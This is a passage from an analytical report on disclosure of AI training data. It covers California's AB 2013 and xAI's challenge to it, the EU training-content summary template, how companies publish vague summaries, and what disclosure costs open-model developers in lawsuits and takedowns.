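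Attestations are useful only if a program checks them and rejects whatever fails. The second pair of Ultralytics releases lacked attestations, and people installed them anyway. A training program could reject any file without the expected attestation from each processing step, much as the one in *Poisoned Acoustics* stops when the root doesn't match. This would catch a file that someone slipped into storage, but not one that a compromised processing step produced and signed.

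A second build is again the best remedy for that. SLSA recommends that independent parties rebuild software from its source on their own machines and compare the results. An outside organisation could do the same for part of a corpus by running the developer's published code on the original files from Common Crawl. This would require code that gives identical output every time and fixed versions of the developer's filters and classifiers. The comparison would expose text that the developer, an employee or an intruder had added after the crawl, but not a malicious page that Common Crawl had stored, because both builds would include it.

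## Disclosure laws and the incentives to say little

An outside organisation can rebuild part of a corpus only if it has the developer's code, filters and source files, and commercial developers seldom publish these voluntarily. California and the European Union now require developers to publish at least a summary of their training data. Neither requires a hash, so the summary isn't tied to a particular set of files. Both also leave developers considerable choice about how much to reveal.

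### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, and reaches back to systems released since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which reprints much of a court order on the law, gives the twelve topics that the summary has to address:

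- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range, and their types
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information, or aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or processed it, and why
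- the period of collection, and the date of first use
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the twelve are yes-or-no questions, and "yes" would arguably be enough to answer most of those. An earlier version of the bill required more. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how industry groups objected that the bill was technically difficult and vague, and that it did too little to protect trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the data with a high-level summary, and let developers give the number of data points as a range.

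AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it. Enforcement will probably come through California's Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for enforcement funding. Under that law the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but AB 2013 doesn't define a violation. A large company would owe almost nothing if each missing summary counted as one violation, but could owe billions if there were one for each Californian who used the system.

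Private parties have less to gain. As Shen and colleagues explain, they can sue only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, and losing money because it trained on their work is not enough. Even then they can win only an injunction or restitution. A novelist who suspects that a company trained on their books would usually do better to sue for copyright infringement.

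### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the law on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary that, by its own account, gave away no trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) goes through the order in detail.

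xAI argued that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had written mostly about AI companies in general. The company hadn't claimed that its own datasets were unusual in content or size, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

xAI's free speech argument came closer to succeeding. American courts are usually strict with laws that force a company to speak to the public, but more lenient if the speech is commercial. Bernal decided the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. The state must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, Bernal found xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point but hadn't shown that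 it was likely to.

xAI also called the law vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" and its list of topics isn't exhaustive. Bernal noted that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the main constitutional questions will stay open whichever side wins it.

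California has plenty of support in the appeal. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief which argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require the disclosure of accurate facts about a product. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes another brief, in which researchers warn that undisclosed data can hide illegal material and benchmark contamination.

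The state's lawyers answer the trade-secret argument by stressing that the summaries can be very general. But the more general the summaries are, the less they advance the interest the law is supposed to serve, which is helping people choose between models. Bernal anticipated this problem, and wrote that the litigation might yet show high-level summaries to be of limited use for important consumer decisions.

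### The EU template and what falls below its thresholds

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers must fill in. They have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale in August 2025.

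The form is more specific than California's list. It covers every stage of training and has separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The developer must reveal more in some parts than in others.

A developer has to name a publicly available dataset only if it is "large". A text dataset is large if, after filtering, it makes up more than 3% of all the publicly available text used in training. At most 33 datasets can each exceed 3%, so a developer who used the 68 datasets behind Agaram, the Tamil model, could leave at least 35 unnamed.

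If all 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's final mix counted as publicly available, the threshold would be about 178 billion tokens. The web pages, scientific PDFs and code would exceed it. The arXiv papers, the FineMath pages and Wikipedia would each fall below it, because together they make up only about 3% of the mix. A freely downloadable collection of 200,000 books would also fall below it. At 130,000 tokens each, the books would come to 26 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the mix. The developer would still have to describe its smaller datasets in general terms, perhaps mentioning that some contain copyrighted books, but wouldn't have to name the collection.

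On the form, a developer lists the top 10% of domain names, by amount of content, for the pages it crawled itself. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. A developer that ran a crawl as large as Common Crawl's in August 2026, and kept pages from all 33.1 million domains, would list 3.3 million of them and leave out nearly 30 million. The list would take up perhaps 50 megabytes. The crawl fetched about 65 pages per domain on average, so the list would very likely include a clinic with 3,310 pages but probably not a personal blog with 20. A small company that ran the same crawl could list only 1,000 names, which would almost certainly not include the clinic.

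These rules about domains don't apply if the developer downloads the same pages from Common Crawl. The pages then count as a public dataset, and the developer only has to name the dataset, link to it and outline how they chose which parts to use. The clinic would learn from such an entry only that its pages may have been used.

The form requires even less detail about other sources. For data licensed from rightsholders, the developer ticks "yes" and marks the type of content, such as text or video. The developer must name private datasets from other suppliers only if they are already publicly known. It reports the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Alibaba's purchasing model, trained on about 100 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as Olmo 3.

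### What companies have published

Under AB 2013, OpenAI posted a short document that covers all its systems and sorts their data into four groups: public material, synthetic data, data from partners, and whatever users and human trainers supplied. The company dates the start of its collection to about 2018. Google also published a brief statement covering all its generative AI, from Gemini to advertising and YouTube, though it acknowledges that some datasets may contain copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, because it tries to address every required topic and describes how the company acquired and processed data. They conclude that none of the three is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

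These statements would be nearly useless for tracing a hijacked clinic page. OpenAI's four groups cover almost everything a company could train on, so its statement rules out almost nothing. The statement would also stay true if OpenAI replaced most of its corpus.

The EU summaries are easier to compare because they follow a common form. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched model pages, technical reports and company websites in January 2026 for all the summaries they could find. They found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that Microsoft had not labelled as an EU summary. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

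They graded the five documents on 242 small questions, such as whether the developer had given a contact address. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1, with more important questions weighted more heavily. One person scored each document and another checked the result. The answers fed into two overall scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

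| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.90% | 97.14% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.02% | 71.11% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 86.97% | 94.74% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.50% | 86.01% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.30% | 24.54% |

Phi-4's document did badly partly because of answers like "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which was the response to a question about whether Microsoft had trained on public data.

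A high score doesn't always mean that readers learn a lot. Bria, for example, trained only on licensed data. The form has few questions about such data, and the graders ignored questions that didn't apply. They also couldn't confirm that the answers were true, because they didn't have the training data. Small differences between scores probably mean little, because the overall scores don't quite match the section scores they are supposed to average. The section scores for usefulness average about 70% for SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, which would reverse the order of the two models.

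Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that if small teams can fill in the form, large companies can too. That seems right about the effort required. But Apertus and SmolLM3 come from projects that want to publish their data, so they had less to lose by describing it.

The large companies started to publish as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, the group behind the assessment had found 39 summaries. A 2 December copy of the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), lists 80, of which the lab had graded 64. It also lists 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none, although the lab calls this analysis preliminary, and another model's summary may cover some of them.

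| Usefulness grade | Summaries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 7 | Apertus, Pleias 1.0 |
| B+ | 4 | SmolLM3, Adobe Firefly |
| C+ or C | 26 | Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.5 |
| D+, D or F | 27 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4 |

All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received D+ for usefulness. Enforcement seems to have led companies to publish the form, but not many fill it in well yet. That may change, since the Commission's AI Office is investigating compliance, according to reporting by the news site Euractiv that the lab cites.

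### When leaving a source out pays

Suppose a developer has trained on a source whose owner might sue. If it names the source, the owner finds out. If it leaves the source out, the owner may never find out, but the developer risks a penalty for the false summary as well as the lawsuit. It saves money on average by leaving the source out if

p × F < (1 − p) × w × L

where p is the chance that the omission comes to light, F the penalty for it, w the chance that an owner who knows about the source wins or settles, and L what the developer would then pay. The left side is the expected penalty. The right side is the liability that disclosure invites and silence would avoid.

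*Bartz v. Anthropic* gives an idea of how large L can be. Authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. At that rate, the 200,000 books that the EU form would let a developer leave unnamed would cost $600 million.

In the EU, the fine F can be up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million. A company would need a turnover of $50 billion for the maximum fine to match the *Bartz* settlement.

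Suppose that this $10 billion company faces a claim as large as the one in *Bartz*, that the owners would succeed half the time if they knew their works had been used, and that an omission has a 10% chance of being discovered. Both probabilities are invented. The expected penalty is $30 million and the expected liability avoided is $675 million, so the company saves $645 million on average by staying silent. Disclosure becomes cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeds about 71%. At a 10% chance, the fine would have to exceed $6.75 billion, about two thirds of turnover, for disclosure to be cheaper.

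The chance of discovery may well be low. Membership inference gives outsiders only weak evidence, and the Commission states that the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works. Owners mostly have to rely on leaks, models that reproduce their text, or documents that courts force companies to hand over.

The result depends heavily on how the developer obtained the data. The judge in *Bartz* had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. If the developer had bought its books and the owners had only a 1% chance of success, the avoided liability would fall to $13.5 million, less than the expected fine. Silence would also look less attractive if the calculation included bad publicity and the risk that a court treats concealment as evidence of wilful infringement, which carries much higher damages in the United States.

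A vague summary avoids most of the liability that a lie would, with a much smaller risk of a penalty, so few companies need to lie. A developer can truthfully say that its data includes "publicly available" text whether the text came from a licensed archive or from a pirated library that anyone can download, and can defend the statement as a high-level summary. Shen and colleagues make the related argument that developers may rationally accept the low risk of a penalty for not disclosing to avoid larger claims under copyright or privacy law.

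The summaries companies have published fit this reasoning, though they don't prove the companies' motives. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's summary had no information about scraped domains, and that no company's summary mentioned a data source that was then the subject of a lawsuit over AI training. Naming one could give the other side useful evidence. New cases keep arriving. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have sued the companies behind Grok over allegedly pirated books.

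### Saying little while complying

Companies have already used several methods to publish summaries with little information. Some of these methods probably break the EU rules, but the companies can at least show that they published a summary.

The most common way to say little is to use broad categories, as OpenAI and Google did in California. A subtler way is to name a source but leave out the detail that would make the name useful. Most of the summaries that the AI Accountability Lab had seen by August named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl every month or so, and a reader can't check whether a page was included without knowing which crawls the developer used. The lab also found that no company had listed the domains it crawled, although the form asks for them, and that some, including Mistral, hadn't named their crawlers, which makes it hard for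 website owners to block them.

Hedged wording has a similar effect. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did so for this model. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material in its section on illegal content. That is one of the more important entries on the form, because Stanford found such material in LAION-5B.

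Some companies make it hard to tell which summary applies to which model. Google covered families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. That could be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna, because the developer of a modified model has to report only the data it added and can refer readers to the original's summary. This rule can leave a gap if the original was on the market before August 2025, because its summary isn't due until August 2027. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 appeared to be in this position, and the assessors didn't mark it down because they weren't sure what the law required.

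xAI told the court that full compliance would require it to disclose more than it had posted, and that the additional information was a trade secret. Judge Bernal let the company sue because California hadn't ruled out enforcing its disclosure law against it.

The rules leave open other ways to hide a source, though no one has shown a company using them. One is to buy data through an intermediary. A developer that crawls a newspaper's website may have to list the newspaper's domain, but if it buys the same articles from a data broker that isn't publicly known to hold them, it can describe them as "news text in English". Reflection refers in a technical report to unnamed "third-party providers" of web pages, which shows that such suppliers exist. It doesn't show that Reflection was hiding a source, because companies buy data for many ordinary reasons and the report isn't an EU summary.

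Another possibility is to have a model rewrite the articles. In the synthetic data section of the EU form, developers have to name the models that generated the data and, for models that aren't on the market, may have to describe what those models were trained on. They don't have to list the texts that a model was given to rewrite. A developer could therefore report a rewritten newspaper archive as the output of a named model, without naming the newspaper. The Commission would probably object if the developer had crawled the originals itself, because the form covers domains whose content the developer "crawled or scraped and used". The developer could reply that it had trained only on the rewrites. Mass rewriting is already normal practice, as the Nemotron-CC collections show, so the Commission will probably have to settle this.

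Finally, a developer could write its disclosure to score well with graders. Blankvoort and colleagues count the form's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more, so a company could raise its score by describing its tokenizer at length and still omit the list of domains. The weights limit this, and the assessors took points off Apertus for irrelevant material. But their framework has 46 questions on crawled data, so a developer could probably miss the most important ones and still collect a fair number of points from the others. The tool behind the Hugging Face completeness scores has the same weakness, because it checks only whether a field is filled in.

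### Objections to public summaries

xAI's main complaint is that disclosure helps its competitors. In the motion that Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes, the company says the law gives them "a roadmap" to how it trains its models. Its later brief argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect.

This worry is reasonable for some kinds of detail. Developers spend a lot of computing power to find a good mix of sources, as the Olmo team did with its many tiny models, and a rival who knew the mix could skip that work. The EU form avoids this problem by not asking for it. The argument is much weaker for the fact that a company used Common Crawl, since nearly everybody does, and weaker still for answers such as whether the data includes personal information. xAI accepted in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets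 overlap, and it will have a better case if it can identify a source or cleaning method that rivals don't know about.

Other critics think the laws require too little, or the wrong things. Shen and colleagues describe three "fallacies", the first of which is a gap between the purpose of a law and the information it requires. Writers who want to find out whether a company used their work need to be able to submit a text and get a yes or no answer, which neither California nor the EU requires. An auditor judging whether a dataset represents the public fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

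AI transparency laws also cannot rely on companies to fill in the forms accurately without anyone checking. They borrow from the nutrition label, which has a poor record. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A training summary is harder to check because only the developer holds the corpus, whereas anyone can buy a tin of soup and send it to a laboratory.

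Disclosure may not change what companies do. The evidence is mostly from other fields, where people often don't read or understand what companies disclose. It's too early to tell whether training summaries will do better. But a summary can be useful even if few people read it. If it lists domains, a single security researcher or newspaper lawyer who finds a particular one can act on it.

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, makes a different objection, that even a detailed list of contents wouldn't explain why the developer chose them. For instance, companies don't reveal how their crawlers prioritise pages, and earlier research suggests that this ordering can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Documentation written afterwards also tends to make a messy series of choices look orderly, and therefore less open to challenge.

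Orr's criticism is strongest when the concern is bias. A list of websites can show that a corpus has few pages in Swahili, but not whether a language filter, a quality classifier or the crawler was responsible, which a developer would have to know to fix the shortage. For other purposes, what the corpus contains matters more than why the material was included. A team tracing false dosing advice needs to know whether a page containing that advice is in the corpus, but not why the crawler visited the site. Current summaries don't help much with either task.

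### Showing the data to a regulator instead

Some of the conflict comes from the requirement to publish. A developer could instead confidentially give a regulator or an approved auditor a document-level list or access to the corpus itself. Shen and colleagues list several claims, such as the absence of personal information, that regulators may be able to check only with access to the training data.

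Confidential access would address much of xAI's objection about competitors and might also be easier to defend in court. According to PPC Land, Bernal distinguished laws that make a company report to the government from laws that make it speak directly to the public. Laws of the second kind normally face the strictest test unless the speech is commercial.

It could also change the incentives. If an auditor's spot checks raised the chance of discovery in the earlier example from 10% to 80%, the expected fine would be $240 million, more than the $150 million in avoided liability. The present fine, which is far too small at a 10% chance of discovery, would then be enough to make honesty the better choice for the company.

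If the regulator kept the list secret, even authors whose books were on it would never find out. As a partial remedy, the European Commission recommends letting rightsholders ask a developer whether it scraped and used content from a particular website. But the developer doesn't have to answer, and nobody checks the answers it gives. The arrangement would be much stronger if the regulator held the list and answered the questions. Courts already allow something similar in individual cases, as when a US district court let the authors' side inspect training data in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, but that helps only people who can afford to sue.

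Regulators would also need staff who could search a corpus of several trillion tokens and judge what they found. The food inspectors' record isn't encouraging, and Shen and colleagues doubt that California's government has much expertise in AI. Outsiders can notice things that officials wouldn't think to look for, as Stanford's researchers did with LAION's public list. A confidential system would need to give such researchers access, perhaps on the condition that they not publish the developer's secrets.

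A regulator would also have to make sure it had received the real list. The developer could publish the Merkle root of its corpus when it finished training and give the regulator the full list later. If the developer had removed an embarrassing source in the meantime, the list would no longer match the root. Neither law requires developers to publish a root.

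## What disclosure costs open models

A developer that publishes its corpus gives anyone with a complaint the exact list of sources, while one that keeps its corpus private can describe it in a few vague paragraphs, even if it chose its sources less carefully. If rightsholders mainly sue the developers whose data they can read about, a duty to publish a data bill of materials could discourage the most open projects.

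### Three kinds of developer

| Developer | What it usually publishes already | What a data bill of materials would add | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (sells access to the model) | Broad categories of data | Named sources, amounts and hashes | Lawsuits, help to competitors, breaking contracts with data suppliers |
| Open-weight (publishes the weights) | The size of the corpus and some processing steps | Named sources, amounts and hashes | Lawsuits over a model it can't recall |
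| Fully open (publishes weights, data and code) | The corpus, or the means to rebuild it | Fixed versions, hashes, the rights basis of each source, a history of removals | Takedown of its data, and lawsuits that start from its own list |

Open-weight developers publish less about their data than the word "open" suggests. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 items about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 items, compared with 16.07 for the 14 fully open releases. Part of that gap results from how the releases were grouped, because access to data and code also determined which group a release belonged to. But only one of the open-weight releases met the item on naming public datasets.

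Developers also often disclose less about a new model than about the one before it. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. Meta's first Llama paper listed its data sources and the share of each, but its later papers give no comparable breakdown.

Fully open projects have gaps too. None of the 14 met the item on the corpus's languages, and only three met the item on its subject matter. Anyone could identify the languages and subjects from the released text, but that takes work, so a structured record would be useful even for these projects.

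Such projects are rare among well-known models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe expected by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

### Computing, storage and staff time

Hashing takes very little compute. At four bytes per token, Olmo 3's final mix is about 24 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in under seven hours. A document-level list of that mix would take up 770 gigabytes and cost roughly $15 a month to store at typical cloud prices.

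Staff time is a bigger expense, but developers seldom publish how many hours they spent. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It describes a corpus built entirely from public-domain and openly licensed text. The team checked the 1,000 largest websites in their web data by hand and picked out more than 2,000 YouTube channels. If each website and channel took 15 minutes, which is a guess, the work took about 750 hours, or about five months for one person.

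A large company can easily do that, and a small team probably can too. But at the same speed, checking all 33.1 million domains in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would take about 4,500 working years. A developer therefore has to limit itself to sources that people can check, or accept that nobody has checked the rights to most of its web text.

### The price of openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues accepted only text under licences that let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which excludes licences that ban commercial use or adaptation. To avoid "license laundering", where somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give, they dropped several collections, including YouTube Commons and a set of Hacker News discussions. They also left out model-written text, because nobody has settled whether a developer can freely license the output of a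 model trained on unlicensed data.

For web pages, a program searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. Many matches were false, because a page may credit a Creative Commons photograph and still contain ordinary copyrighted text. The team therefore kept pages only from the large websites it had checked, and only if everything on the site carried such a licence. It warns that some wrongly licensed text may still have got through.

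The result was 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books, research papers and code. That is perhaps 1.9 trillion tokens, or about a third of Olmo 3's final mix, and filtering reduced it. To train on 1 trillion tokens, the team repeated some sources about six times.

The fairest test of quality used small models, each with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 28 billion tokens of text. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora on every benchmark. The model trained on FineWeb, a filtered web collection not limited to openly licensed text, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model beat it on two tests of academic knowledge but did much worse on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and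 sport.

Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and token budget on more than half the benchmarks, and by a wide margin on code. Those models date from 2023, so Comma's better training methods may have made up for weaker data. A second version, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2, but its training data repeated some sources up to 16 times.

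At an equal and fairly small training budget, using only openly licensed text seems to lower scores only slightly on most tests. The limited supply of such text is a larger disadvantage. Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model similar in size to Comma, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most benchmarks. No openly licensed corpus comes close to that size.

### What the newest open projects record

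Most fully open projects are less strict, and accept downloadable web text even if its authors never licensed it. Apertus, from Swiss public institutions, is one of the best documented. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a public list that gives the version and licence of every dataset. The project excluded subsets that were for non-commercial use or research only, and those with "share-alike" terms, which require adaptations to carry the same licence. But two filtered web collections supply about two thirds of the text in the first two training stages. As Kandpal and colleagues point out, an open licence on a collection doesn't cover the individual pages in it.

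Apertus also respects robots.txt, the file that states what crawlers may copy from a website. When a site opts out, the team removes its pages from older crawls too. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images, the team considered keeping only images from websites listed in its robots.txt database, but this would have discarded about 96% of the collection. It chose instead to remove only images from websites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2%. Almost all of the difference comes from websites whose preferences the team didn't know. The team reports that it couldn't apply opt-outs to some other datasets because the original page addresses were missing.

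Other projects document different things:

- The Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate stages of *Olmo 3*. Ai2, as the institute calls itself, began another week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026.
- Marin, an open project backed by a non-profit, released its Snowball model in October. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that everything needed to reproduce it is public on GitHub and Discord. There is also a map of the 14 post-trained models that led to the release. A chat server is a poor substitute for a structured record, though, because a program can't easily search it for a dataset.
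- *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S. Outsiders can rebuild about 99% of its training mix, but not the part from Genios, a commercially licensed corpus. The Open Source Initiative's definition allows this if the developer documents the missing data. A stricter European proposal would require every token to be shareable.
- *Wieszcz-XIX*, the small project on old Polish texts, publishes the legal basis for using each document. It also gives a contact for takedown requests and publishes the rule it uses to exclude documents. Few developers of web-scale corpora could match this, since most of their text is recent and has no clear licence.

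Openness can also stop a project from buying data. Feuer writes that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young labs buy closed datasets from brokers. The project estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That gap doesn't measure the effect of disclosure, because the models also differ in how much computing power was used to make them. When the team adjusted for computing power, Snowball ranked slightly ahead of its rivals, but the lead wasn't statistically significant and Feuer calls the method immature.

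### Whether openness is punished

Books3 is the clearest evidence that a published list can lead to a lawsuit. It contains the text of about 196,640 books from a pirate website. The research group EleutherAI included it in the Pile, a public training corpus, and the company Together AI copied it into RedPajama. Hugging Face removed Books3 in October 2023 after complaints of copyright infringement. A developer's statement that it had trained on the Pile or RedPajama then served as evidence that it had used Books3.

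Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Martinez-Conde v. Apple* (2025), a complaint by two neuroscientists, quotes the model card for Apple's open-weight OpenELM models, which named both the Pile and RedPajama. For its commercial models, Apple referred only to "publicly available" and "open-sourced" datasets. The complaint argues that these probably included Books3 too, partly because Apple already had a copy. Apple's openness about a research model thus helped the plaintiffs make a claim about a product whose data it had not disclosed.

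Bursor & Fisher's *Kleiner v. Adobe* (2026) links the plaintiff's book to Adobe's small SlimLM models through SlimPajama, which Adobe had named as their training data. SlimPajama is a cleaned version of RedPajama, which contained Books3, which contained the book. But a dataset's name doesn't show whether a particular book survived the cleaning. A developer that names only the dataset invites claims from every author in Books3, including any whose books it never trained on. A document-level record would rule out those authors' claims, but it would also confirm that the developer trained on the other authors' books.

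A case against Databricks allows a closer comparison because it covers one model with a published data mix and one without. *Authors' Copyright Suit Against Databricks Will Continue* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that five authors allege both the MPT and DBRX models involved Books3. MosaicML, which Databricks owns, had published MPT's data mix, which included the books part of RedPajama. Databricks had published no such list for DBRX. *Databricks Beats Authors' Copyright Claims Over One AI Model* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge dismissed the DBRX claim as too vague and left the MPT claim in place.

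Secrecy protected DBRX for only eight months. The MPT claim kept the case going, and the company had to hand over internal documents. The authors used them to write a more specific claim about DBRX. In April 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let that claim proceed in *In Re Mosaic LLM Litigation* (2026). Databricks objected that the authors alleged copying only during DBRX's development, not in its final training data. The judge decided that this question needed evidence and couldn't be settled so early. An accurate list of the final corpus may therefore omit the data that leads to a lawsuit, because developers often test datasets that they don't end up using.

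Other closed or partly closed developers have had mixed results in court. In 2025 a judge dismissed claims over ten Google models because the plaintiffs hadn't connected their works to those models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). But Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that a judge allowed claims against Nvidia even over "unidentified models".

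Keeping training data secret also doesn't prevent lawsuits. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* covers a group of writers' claims against six companies, including Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic, a closed developer, settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. Meta had named Books3 in its first Llama paper. Authors sued over it in 2023, and two years later a judge ruled for Meta on their main claim about training. Meta still faces new cases. Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training* describes one by textbook authors.

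These cases suggest that a published list makes a complaint easier to write and more likely to survive an early challenge. They don't show that open developers lose more often or pay more. Nobody seems to have compared how often rightsholders sue open and closed developers, and lawyers have a reason to choose defendants who can pay, as Apple, Adobe and Nvidia can. A German photographer did sue LAION, a non-profit, over its published list of images, but lost in Hamburg in 2024.

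A successful claim would still be far worse for a small project. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 per registered work. If every book in Books3 qualified, which is unlikely, the minimum would be about $147 million. Apple could pay this, but it would end most non-profit projects.

For fully open projects, takedowns are probably the more common problem. Kandpal and colleagues note that a copyright notice forced the Pile offline, and the Adobe complaint says a Dutch anti-piracy group asked Common Crawl to remove more than two million news articles. After Hugging Face took down Books3, the script that assembled RedPajama could no longer fetch that part of the dataset. The developer of a model trained on the earlier version can keep the list of files and their hashes, but outsiders can no longer lawfully obtain all the files to check against the hashes.

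### What open projects gain

A project that already publishes its corpus has accepted most of this legal risk. It also has the addresses, versions and processing code, so adding a list takes little extra work. Its own staff are likely to benefit first, since they need the same information to rebuild a dataset or answer a takedown request.

Outsiders also check disclosed data for free. They found test questions in Olmo 3's data and abuse images in LAION-5B. Each developer took the blame for a problem that a closed company might have too, which discourages disclosure, but each also got a chance to correct it.

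A detailed record can also help a developer in court, for example by showing that it had a licence for a claimant's book, but only if the record is accurate and covers the datasets used in development.

### How the rules treat small and downstream developers

California's AB 2013 exempts systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence, but not open-source projects or small companies. *Countdown To 2026* (Folks, 2025) explains that the law also covers anyone who substantially modifies a model, including by fine-tuning. In some cases it may cover a "wrapper", a product that passes its users' requests to somebody else's model. The law requires only a high-level summary, so a project with good documentation has little work to do.

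A fine-tuner has a harder problem when the base model's training data is undisclosed, because it can't describe data it has never seen. The statute requires documentation of the data "used by the developer", which suggests that describing the added data is enough. But the summary has to cover the datasets used in developing the system, and a court could decide that these include the base model's. The safest course is probably to name the base model and its exact version, link to the supplier's summary, describe the added data, and mark everything else as unknown.

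The EU's AI Act exempts most developers of open-source models from writing technical documentation for regulators and business customers, but they still have to publish the training summary. Slaughter and May's *Just in time! EU AI Office publishes template* notes that smaller companies also face a lighter requirement for listing crawled domains.

Many small projects are exempt because of the size of their models. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 generally apply the rules only to models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A common estimate is

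operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

This gives 4.2 × 10²² for the first Comma model, less than half the threshold. It gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.0, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the rules cover that model.

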